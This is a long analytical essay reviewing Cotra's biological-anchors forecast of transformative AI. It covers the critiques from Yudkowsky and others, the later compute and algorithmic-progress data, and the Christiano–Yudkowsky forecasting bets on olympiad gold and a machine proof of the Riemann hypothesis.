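After 2022, Cotra mostly stopped forecasting transformative AI as the report defined it and instead gave dates for narrower milestones. In one later comment, she gave a milestone much weaker than transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and about a 10% chance by 2031 or 2032. She has pointed out that when the expected date is only a few years away, the choice of definition can double or triple the time to a forecaster's median.

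In January 2026, Cotra wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that a population of AI systems able to survive and grow without any humans was plausible within five to ten years. This milestone is demanding because the systems would have to run their own mines, factories and power stations. The same month, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

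Some other forecasters thought 10% was too high. By March, after a new model did unexpectedly well on METR's tasks, Cotra again thought 10% was about right, though she considered full automation much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026. She also raised her forecast for the longest task time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is closer to her original forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks.

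One of Cotra's milestones is "parity" in AI research, the point at which removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers* compares forecasts and puts her date for parity in early 2030. She called METR's later report on Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and wrote that, read naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

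In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their largest single reason is METR's estimate, so their dates depend heavily on a number that might be 1.4 instead of 2.

### What nobody can score yet

The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so transformative AI has not arrived and nobody knows how much compute it needs. Cotra's most distinctive assumptions therefore remain untested: the use of the brain's computing power to estimate a model's size, the adjustment for human engineering, and most of the weights on the anchors. The data collected since 2020 show much more about how fast developers are approaching the compute requirement than about how large it is.

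An early arrival of transformative AI would not settle which anchor is right either. If effective training compute grows 10.7-fold a year for ten years from GPT-3, it will reach the equivalent of about 6 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods by 2030. That is 600 times the short-horizon anchor's median, twice the genome anchor's and a fifth of the medium-horizon anchor's, so all three would remain plausible if transformative AI arrived that year. Nor would the 2020 forecast be strictly refuted, because it gave a probability of almost 10% to arrival by then.

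A long delay could be more informative. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate until 2035, it would pass the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP. If the economy were still growing normally by then, that would be evidence against every anchor except evolution. But if budgets stop rising around 2030, as Crox expected, developers will take much longer to reach that amount and test the higher estimates.

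## Is the brain a sound guide at all?

All of Cotra's anchors assume that the computation in brains, or in the evolution that produced them, is a guide to how much computation AI developers will need. Some of her critics rejected that assumption. Others accepted it but thought her dates depended little on the brain.

### Twenty watts

The best-known attack is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), a long dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he notes, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that forecasters overlook this only because they know so little about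 how a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought. In his view, forecasters who understand neither process cannot use one to predict the other.

In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power but not the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

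Scott Alexander illustrated the problem on Astral Codex Ten with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist uses the moon's size as an anchor because the moon travels through space. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. He calculates that ships will be as big as the moon in 2052, using a figure for the moon's diameter that is ten times too small. Even with the right diameter, his method would fail because it tracks the size of ships and leaves out rockets, which space travel depends on.

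Karnofsky answered that he would want to see a forecast based on watts too if power consumption were related to AI performance in the same ways as computation, and nobody had a better measure. AI performance improves as computation increases. Machines began to succeed at vision and speech when they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's computation, and they seemed to have insect-like abilities at around an insect's level.

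This answers the 20-watt comparison well, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Steady improvement with compute makes compute a sensible scale for comparing machines, but it doesn't show where on that scale transformative AI lies. Cotra used the brain to estimate that, and the evidence for doing so is weaker. Alexander noted that Christiano's comparisons of natural and human designs span five orders of magnitude and change over time, since solar panels were far worse a few decades ago. He still found them reassuring, because nature's advantage is usually a few orders of magnitude, which a forecaster can add to the error bars.

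Yudkowsky also treated the brain as an upper limit, confident that someone with the right knowledge could build a mind as powerful as a human's that used fewer operations per second. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do one step after another. By his estimate, the brain's computation also takes about half a million times more energy than physics requires. But his claim is about the computation needed to run a mind, while Cotra's forecast depends mostly on the computation needed to train one.

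### What did Moravec predict?

Yudkowsky also argued from a past forecast. In his dialogue, Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Moravec gets the hardware nearly right, since supercomputers reached his estimate for the brain, 10 trillion operations per second, in 2008, but strong AI does not appear. If Moravec did predict this, comparison with the brain has already failed badly once as a way to forecast AI.

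Several readers disputed this in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Gwern wrote that Moravec had expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the 2020s, and had thought that serious research would require such computers and would then take time. Yudkowsky replied that these were Moravec's views in 1998, and that he might have revised his argument after ten years in which his earlier date came to look less likely.

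Christiano then quoted a sentence he took to be the source of the 2010 date. In it, Moravec expects a supercomputer costing $10 million to match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of large effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins, and called Yudkowsky's version uncharitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, skimmed *Mind Children* itself. He found a prediction of brain-level power on a personal computer in 40 years, or about 2028, and a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

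Yudkowsky's critics had the better reading. In the sentence Christiano quoted, 2010 is the date for an expensive machine with enough power, not for a machine that thinks. If Moravec expected human-level AI between 2028 and 2038, his forecast has not failed, and it falls within the range that most forecasters give today. Yudkowsky therefore loses his clearest example. But Moravec still left out the cost of training, so if his date turns out to be right, luck will deserve some of the credit. (Yudkowsky defended him on this point. In 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it, and hardly anyone imagined spending millions of times more computation on training than on use.)

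Yudkowsky's second historical argument, which he called Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt, is that people always predict AI about 30 years ahead, as Cotra did in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Matthew Barnett tested this on a collection of past predictions and found that the overall trend fitted poorly. Leaving out dates after 2100 gave a better fit, with a median of 25 years ahead. Most forecasts made in 2026 break the pattern by putting AI much less than 30 years away. The pattern was a fair reason to suspect that Cotra had chosen her inputs to reach a respectable date, but it is not evidence about brains.

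### Would better methods come first?

Yudkowsky's other main argument was that if brute force would work only in 2050, developers had 30 years and every incentive to find a method that needed less compute. Cotra had allowed for algorithmic progress, but she treated it as a steady reduction in the compute that one method needs, while he expected developers to switch methods.

He tested her assumption on the past. If methods improve about as fast as she assumed, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. But in 2006, researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The winning 2007 entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model's answers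 by using more compute.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, wrote the most popular reply. He pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. He therefore thought that compute accounted for most of the progress, including many software advances that depended on better hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let old-fashioned game search match AlphaGo. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method benefits from more compute only up to a point, and that new methods mainly move that point further out.

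According to Christiano's figures from computer chess, modern software would have let a team win the 1995 world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending on compute more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore looks more important for matching the play of 1995, but software looks far more important for matching the play of 2015, because the old programs could not reach that level with any amount of compute. This is a problem for Cotra's forecast, which starts from an estimate of what 2020 methods could do with millions or trillions of times more compute than anyone had tried.

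Karnofsky thought a new approach was possible but saw no reason to expect one by 2040. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Researchers may have changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress.

Yudkowsky's view on this has not held up so far. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged that no shift of the kind he expected had occurred. He had suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and he later told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone past the point where he expected the approach to stop. Today's models also depend on reinforcement learning, so they are not a pure test of scaling up text prediction, but deep learning clearly did not stall soon after GPT-3.

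But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. As Alexander describes his reasoning, either deep learning pays off soon or somebody finds something better in the meantime, and both lead to dates before 2050. Yudkowsky had also written that even a modest innovation would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Epoch's figure of a threefold improvement each year is well above that, and it did not take a new paradigm. His example of a possible innovation was the mixture of experts, in which a model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few at a time. He doubted it would lead anywhere, but DeepSeek's models now work this way.

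### A bound in place of a date

Karnofsky had conceded many of these weaknesses before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the method models transformative AI as the product of one enormous run of trial and error, though developers almost certainly won't build it that way. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attracting money and data, until some combination of them could automate enough research. The method also treats compute as the only serious obstacle. Karnofsky rejected Kokotajlo's comparison of Cotra's framework to a climate model, because climate modellers try to include every major factor and Cotra had left out some obvious ones.

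He used the method to decide which dates would surprise him. Cotra projected that by 2060 a project could afford almost any training run anyone had argued was necessary, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 it could afford as much computation as all the animals in history had performed. He turned this into rough probabilities and gave the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

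| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

An upper bound is easier to defend against the 20-watt argument than an estimate is. If one way of building transformative AI costs a certain amount of compute, the cheapest way costs no more than that, however differently it uses the compute. The differences between brains and machines therefore don't matter, as long as the expensive way works. In symbols, with T for the arrival of transformative AI and B for the brute-force method:

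P(T by a given year) ≥ P(B works, and a project can afford it and tries it, by that year)

Yudkowsky objected to the bound because he thought a brain-sized network trained as Cotra described would probably not reach human-level intelligence at all. Cotra gave only 10% to the possibility that none of her amounts of compute would be enough. Someone who gives it 60% has to lower the highest probability the forecast can reach from 90% to 40%. The lowered forecast is still a minimum, since other methods might succeed first, but it is too low to support Karnofsky's probability of two-thirds by 2100 without further argument.

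Whether a bound holds also depends on which biological quantity sets it. Kosoy suggested that a bound holds if the methods available to researchers are at least as good as the one biology uses. She pointed out that Moravec's figure, the speed at which one brain runs, cannot be the right quantity, because computers passed it years ago. Evolution is the safest choice, since it did produce intelligence. But Cotra's 10^41 FLOP counts only nervous systems, and actually repeating evolution would also require simulating bodies and their surroundings. Adam Shimi, another commenter, thought that Yudkowsky would accept a full simulation of evolution as an upper bound but would consider the number too large to help with dates.

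Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents also pointed out that he had contradicted himself. He had argued both that Cotra's method might not work and that her estimate was predictably too high. But if her method might not work, transformative AI could need more compute than she thought. He admitted there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He thought Cotra's calculation was very weak evidence about the date, and he believed for other reasons that her dates were too late. His case for earlier dates therefore depends on his judgement of how fast research will advance, and no longer on the flaws in the brain comparison.

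### Does the result restate Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected to the other half of the calculation. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argued that Cotra's model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue indefinitely. If computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody can eventually afford even an absurd project such as repeating evolution, and the biology adds little to the forecast.

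Cotra's own figures partly support him. If the price of computing stayed at its 2020 level, 1% of American GDP in 2100 would buy about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor's median would still be 3 × 10^31 FLOP after the full thousandfold saving from better algorithms, about 140 times more than that budget could buy. At 2020 prices, most of her anchors would remain unaffordable this century.

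Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it calculates a date from them. He is right that the assumption doesn't determine the date, since the same price trend gives very different dates for the lifetime and evolution anchors.

Moore's law has also mattered less than either side expected. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, and cheaper computing contributed a factor of about 1.35, or roughly an eighth of the growth in orders of magnitude. The rest came from larger budgets, longer training runs and better methods. Nostalgebraist made a better point in what Alexander calls an aside, where he complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. His example was her forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be her largest error.

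### Averaging rival hypotheses

David Roodman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, raised a more technical objection when he reviewed a draft in April 2020. Cotra had averaged the probability distributions of anchors that contradict one another. Roodman argued that the anchors were all estimates of the same quantity. If so, a forecaster should multiply the distributions and rescale the result, as statisticians do with several uncertain measurements of one length.

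Averaging two anchors' distributions can give a very different result from multiplying them. Suppose one anchor has its median at 10^31 FLOP and another at 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging produces a distribution with two humps, one around each median. Multiplying produces a single hump at about 3 × 10^34, narrower than either original and in a region where both originals have low probability.

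Readers of the review replied that the anchors are competing hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, not measurements. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors cannot both be right, so a forecaster should give each a probability and take a weighted average of their distributions, rather than assume the answer lies between them. The readers were right about those two anchors, and multiplying the distributions would have made the forecast look more precise than it was.

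Roodman's objection to the evolution anchor was stronger. One reader noted that Cotra treated it as a generous upper limit, and averaging a limit with best guesses mixes two kinds of number. Roodman preferred a single model with two levels of training, much like the inner and outer loops of meta-learning, with the researchers' search for better designs as the outer loop. His approach would have made the computation needed to find a good learner an explicit part of the calculation, whereas Cotra spread it across anchors that imply different amounts.

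### What did Open Philanthropy believe?

Four years after his essay on the report's reasoning, Yudkowsky turned to its influence. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had held badly mistaken views about AI timelines and risks, had let those views control their funding, and had promoted them over saner ones. Cotra's report was his main example for timelines. He recalled staff telling him in person that he would have to address the outlook it represented if he wanted a grant for his institute. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

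He did not think the 10% chance of AI by 2036 counted as a defence. He compared it to an expert aboard a sinking ship announcing, as passengers start to head for the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance the ship will sink within a week.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to draw their probability curves for human-level AI. The eight medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of them was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI earlier than Cotra's report did. Owen Cotton-Barratt, also from Oxford, had seen the report as an earnest attempt to work something out in public. Yudkowsky agreed that the attempt was earnest, but said its authors had not realised how hard it was to keep their dates from drifting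 towards what funders and friends found comfortable.

People with inside knowledge gave a similar account on the forum LessWrong, under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff had expected AI within 30 years, and that most of the foundation's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios in which AI came sooner and posed higher risks than Yudkowsky described. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's model of faster progress two months after ChatGPT's release, but an engineer who had worked on the model said that its basic structure had existed since December 2021.

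These recollections are better evidence against the charge about funding than against the charge about publicity. The foundation's best-known public forecasts were Cotra's median of about 2050 and Karnofsky's 50% by 2060. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they worried that openness would draw others into building AI. If that memory is accurate, the dates outsiders saw were later than the ones some insiders believed.

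That does not mean the report misled most readers. Cotra had said that her numbers were not the foundation's official view, and most people at the time expected much slower progress than she did. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that the largest training run in 2050 would cost only $300 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. For most readers, the report was a reason to expect AI sooner. It could have misled the smaller group who already expected AI around 2030 and moved their forecasts later because of her median.

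Some participants questioned whether Yudkowsky's dates had proved any more accurate. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, though Astral Codex Ten says he was not entirely serious. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky answered that his real reply to Cotra had been that neither of them knew. Barnett pointed out that Cotra's forecast was for an economy growing ten times faster, which he did not expect until about 2045.

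### One spreadsheet, many dates

Kokotajlo offered a different defence. Cotra had published her model as a spreadsheet so that readers could change the inputs. He recalled setting each input at the time to the value he thought most likely and getting a median forecast of about 2030. He disagreed with her mainly about the compute requirement. In 2021 he had written that 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods would probably be enough, whereas by his account Cotra gave this only about a 50% chance. He also suspected that the requirement would fall faster than she projected.

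Yudkowsky objected that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, people should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that his own intuitions still played a central role. But as far as he could tell, he said, experimenting with the model had changed those intuitions.

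Other people have obtained very different dates from the same calculation. In 2022 Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the maximum budget to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower progress in hardware and faster progress in algorithms. His median was about 2065. The superforecasters' growth rates gave about 2090. Crox later reached about 2030 with Davidson's version, mostly by correcting the growth rates, while Kokotajlo had reached a similar date mainly by lowering the requirement.

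The calculation is evidence for 2030, or any other year, only if its inputs are. But anyone who uses it to argue for a date has to state the assumptions behind that date, and others can check some of them. By 2025 Epoch's data had shown that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was much too low, and anyone could enter the new rate and see what changed. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not imagine building anything sound on her foundation. If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, he used her model years ago to reach a date that many forecasters now share, though only by replacing most of her judgements with his own.

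### What a small fast learner would settle

A small model that quickly learned unfamiliar work would support Yudkowsky's claim that method matters more than scale. Suppose a billion-parameter model trained for $9,000 at 2020 prices met all five conditions. The same computation would probably have cost less than a million dollars in the mid-2000s, so well-funded laboratories could have paid for it for about 20 years but would not have known how to train such a model. That would be a serious counterexample to Shulman's view that software advances mostly follow from better hardware.

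The result would do less harm to brain-based bounds. An upper bound allows for the discovery of a method that needs less compute, so the evolution anchor could remain valid as a ceiling but be far too high to help predict a date. To refute it, developers would have to use that much compute in a faithful attempt and fail. The small model also would not replace the brain as proof of what a given amount of computation can do. Human brains, each using roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, run science, industry and government. A model that learned one new trade with far less compute would not yet have shown that the rest can be done with so little.

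## Which evidence should move a forecaster?

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at DeepMind, complained that nobody could say how Gato should change his timeline without knowing what he had expected. He had adopted Cotra's dates, which already assumed that models would keep getting better at short tasks, so he learned nothing new from one more model that was good at them.

Shah had changed his mind greatly once, over OpenAI's Dota program. He had expected such a long game to need a new method for dividing it into stages, but OpenAI succeeded with a standard training algorithm. He spent more than a year looking for an account of AI progress that explained why that had worked. He guessed that the people pressing him about Gato had noticed that their forecast dates were earlier than his and wanted to know why. Asking him that directly would have been better than asking about Gato.

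### Results that a forecaster already expects

Shah was appealing to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Let A be the arrival of transformative AI by some year, and let E be a result that might or might not appear. Then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(no E) × P(A given no E)

A forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities she would hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she expects next year's results, on average, to make her more confident, she should be more confident already.

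The same arithmetic applies to a mean date. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that some model will pass a hard programming exam within a year, and a pass would make her mean date one year earlier. A failure would then have to make it four years later, because the two expected shifts must balance (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). If a failure would barely change her date, a pass should not change it by a whole year.

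Her forecast may still move earlier many times in a row. With five independent exams at the same odds, there is about a 33% chance that models pass all of them, which would correctly move her forecast five years earlier. She would go wrong if she ignored the exams that models fail, which is easy to do because companies announce successes but not the absence of an expected result.

The rule holds exactly for probabilities and means but only roughly for medians. Cotra's forecast has no mean date, because it gives no date for the 10% chance that none of her anchors is enough. The rule still helps in judging how far the forecast should move if a small fast learner is absent, compared with how far it should move if one appears. Under the illustrative likelihoods given earlier, there was an 11% chance of seeing such a learner by now, and seeing it would have moved the median about fifteen years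 earlier. If a mean date moved that far, the learner's absence should move it later by a little less than two years.

Evidence can also help decide between two forecasters if one expected it more than the other did. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of late 2021 looking for such evidence.

### A clever idea worth four times the compute

Christiano and Yudkowsky, with Cotra and several others, argued in an online chat and published the transcripts. In one, they and Cotra traced the disagreement to whether powerful AI will resemble an innovation or an industry. Christiano thought innovations usually start small and have little effect. He argued that by the time one matters to the economy, many people are working on it and progress has become fairly smooth, as with computers, aeroplanes and solar panels. Yudkowsky's example was the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew when earlier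 machines had not. He doubted that anyone could have predicted it from trends in travel.

They applied the two pictures to the game of Go. Programs had been improving by about 200 rating points a year, and by DeepMind's figures its AlphaZero program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took roughly five. Christiano first said that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of schedule. After doing the sums and allowing for extra hardware, he raised his estimate to ten years, which he admitted was a lot more. He attributed the jump to the fact that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did.

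A later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came closer to providing a test. They discussed how much a single clever idea could be worth. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if an idea that took little work to find, compared with the work already done on the problem, helped more than spending four times as much on compute. He expected the possible gains to shrink as a field became more crowded. He guessed that they were already below tenfold for machine translation, and he expected less than twofold for work that transforms the economy.

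Yudkowsky expected more large jumps, and he thought that human-level AI would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four.

A fourfold gain is a demanding threshold because, at the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured, it equals about 15 months of progress from the whole field's ideas. Christiano denied that one small group would often supply that much progress at once, but he did not deny that the field could move that fast.

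When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero that November, Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge Christiano's view. Christiano named big applications of AI that came from clever insights in fields where few people were working. For example, he would have been surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

### Were transformers such an idea?

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, in a 2017 paper on translation. Yudkowsky asked whether it would have broken the fourfold limit, and Christiano at first thought it probably would not have. He then looked at the paper's comparisons with earlier systems. The gain in compute seemed to be about a hundredfold for English to German and about tenfold for English to French.

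Christiano said this surprised him and counted against his view. He also suspected something was odd about the figures and wanted to understand them better. Yudkowsky, whose view the figures supported, agreed that someone should check them, since surprising claims in papers are wrong more often than unsurprising ones.

They also read the history differently. Christiano saw the transformer as an existing design with one component removed, and deep learning as many modest improvements made in different places. Yudkowsky thought that the earlier designs, scaled up to the size of the first GPT, would probably have stopped improving or failed outright. In that case, as with the old chess programs, the gain can't be expressed as a multiple of compute. Christiano answered that almost any design works badly far beyond the scale it was built for, unless people keep adjusting it.

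In November he added that transformers were barely visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Both of his observations could be correct. A new design may need a hundredth of the compute in its first paper and still barely change the yearly trend, if people adopt it gradually and the systems they use improve for many reasons. But a forecaster who chooses the graph after seeing the result can use the transformer as evidence for either side of the argument.

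Christiano also objected to arguing from single events. He might give each surprising jump a 10% chance and still expect to see one fairly often. For a jump to count much in Yudkowsky's favor, Yudkowsky had to have given it a higher chance, and so a lower chance to the dull outcomes that usually happen.

Suppose one forecaster expects a big jump on 10% of benchmarks and another expects it on 20%. Each jump doubles the odds in favour of the second forecaster, and each benchmark without one shifts them by a factor of 9 to 8 towards the first. Starting from even odds, one jump in ten benchmarks favours the first forecaster by about 1.4 to 1, while two jumps favour the second by about 1.6 to 1. So a list of famous jumps proves little unless someone also counts the benchmarks without one.

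### Why there was no portfolio of bets

Cotra proposed that she and Yudkowsky take a basket of performance measures, use existing trends to predict how larger models would score, and bet on how many results would land above the prediction within two or three years. She could not see why he would refuse.

Yudkowsky agreed that the disagreement ought to be clearest across many benchmarks, but he doubted that he and Christiano could agree on terms for a bet. Each thought his own view fitted ordinary life, so both would start from the same published trends. If Yudkowsky pointed out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human level to superhuman, Christiano could adopt that trend too, leaving nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky also expected benchmark trends to continue, because people work to raise any score that others are watching, whether or not the underlying ability improves. He thought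 human impressions of intelligence were harder to fool, but also much harder to write into a bet.

Christiano found this frustrating. He had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky liked, and he thought that anyone who called a method of reasoning worthless should be able to name a prediction it would get wrong. He was right about this. If critics can't identify a false prediction that a method makes, they can't claim that experience has refuted it, although the method may still be useless.

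In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shah said the two sides were deadlocked because they agreed on basically everything up to the moment when Yudkowsky expected AI to become general quite suddenly, so no bet could pay out before then. Yudkowsky offered to concede a great victory to Christiano if someone spent $10 trillion on training one model, or if fairly good programmers commonly earned $20 million a year. These signs had the same problem, because they might appear late or never, and their absence in any particular year would not show that Yudkowsky was right.

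Carl Shulman mostly shared Christiano's outlook, but said he would think Yudkowsky was right if progress on automated programming or university competition mathematics sped up sharply because of one local discovery much bigger than the transformer, rather than because of more compute. Yudkowsky accepted this as an early sign but declined to predict that it would appear in the next three years.

The closest thing to an early test was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet built. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's success was noticeable evidence for Christiano, who had predicted it more narrowly. But he would not have been terribly surprised if GPT-4 did well on benchmarks but seemed little smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the scores. He was right, and Yudkowsky later said that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected.

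### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. In November 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low, doubled it, and said "at least 16%". Christiano started at 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after going through ten years of problems and finding that solving four of the six was sometimes enough for gold. He kept 4% as his estimate for AI solving the hardest problem.

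In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. No money was at stake. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if it happened, because he gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. Otherwise, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

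Unusually, Christiano also wrote down how a win would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, might go from 30% to 50%. By conservation of expected evidence, an 8% chance of a win implies that a loss should have lowered the first figure only to about 23.7% and the second to about 28.3%. The large revisions after an unlikely win are therefore consistent with very small ones after a likely loss.

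Christiano also described the bet's limits. He had never worked on automated theorem proving. The field had little investment and no real trend to extrapolate, so a win would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. A reader objected that nobody should double the weight they give Yudkowsky's views because of a question each man had thought about for a few hours. Christiano agreed that this would be unreasonable as a general instruction.

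In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. Some people were confused about whether the deadline for Christiano's prediction was the contest or the end of the year. The page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* includes his clarification that he had been predicting an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

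Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the last, so the result did not contradict his 4% forecast about the hardest problem. He had said that he would update less in that case. Yudkowsky won fairly, but his achievement was modest because he too had thought the result unlikely, giving it a 16% chance.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same talks, Christiano made a forecast about a much harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano would rule out a machine proof before AI had much effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year, a rate at which it doubles about every ten years.

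On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within a day, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The proof came before any acceleration in the world economy, which was still growing at roughly 3% a year.

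Whether the proof was "automated" depends on how much human help the word allows, which Christiano never specified. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes the division of work. Alpöge had the two of them combine ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to apply them to the full problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him, with tens of steps that left him in awe. Claude produced the proof with human guidance, and only a pedantic reading of "automated" would leave the forecast open.

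The proof is harder to interpret as evidence about the two men, because they had not agreed on much. Christiano first assumed that Yudkowsky would put more than 90% on the proof coming before the growth, which would have made the outcome strong evidence for one of them. Yudkowsky replied that he was confident growth would not reach that level before AI ended the world, but much less confident that anyone would get around to proving the Riemann hypothesis by then. He gave a proof about a 65% chance if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was only about five years away.

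| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Odds shift towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky, 2 to 1 |
| Riemann proof first, if the end is far off | 33% | 65% | Yudkowsky, 2 to 1 |
| Riemann proof first, if it is near | 33% | 40% | Yudkowsky, 1.2 to 1 |

The last two rows are rough because Yudkowsky estimated the chance of a proof before the end of the world, while Christiano estimated the chance of one before rapid growth. Yudkowsky then asked Christiano to agree to a weaker claim, that a proof before any large AI-driven growth sounded more like Yudkowsky's world. Christiano would not go that far, because he did not find the idea very surprising. He guessed that formal mathematics was somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might learn to do, and researchers already had an obvious approach that seemed to be working. He also thought growth of 7% would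 come late enough to leave plenty of time for the proof. He thought sudden jumps in performance would be a better test.

By that test, the proof doesn't clearly favour either of them. It followed six months of rapidly improving results. Williams lists a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the Navier-Stokes problem in September and 706 significant results from OpenAI in October. The work came from the largest companies in one of the most heavily funded industries in the world, which looks more like the industry Christiano describes than like the Wright brothers building an aeroplane. But going from a fairly well-known conjecture to the most famous problem in mathematics in half a year is faster than what most people mean by "gradual".

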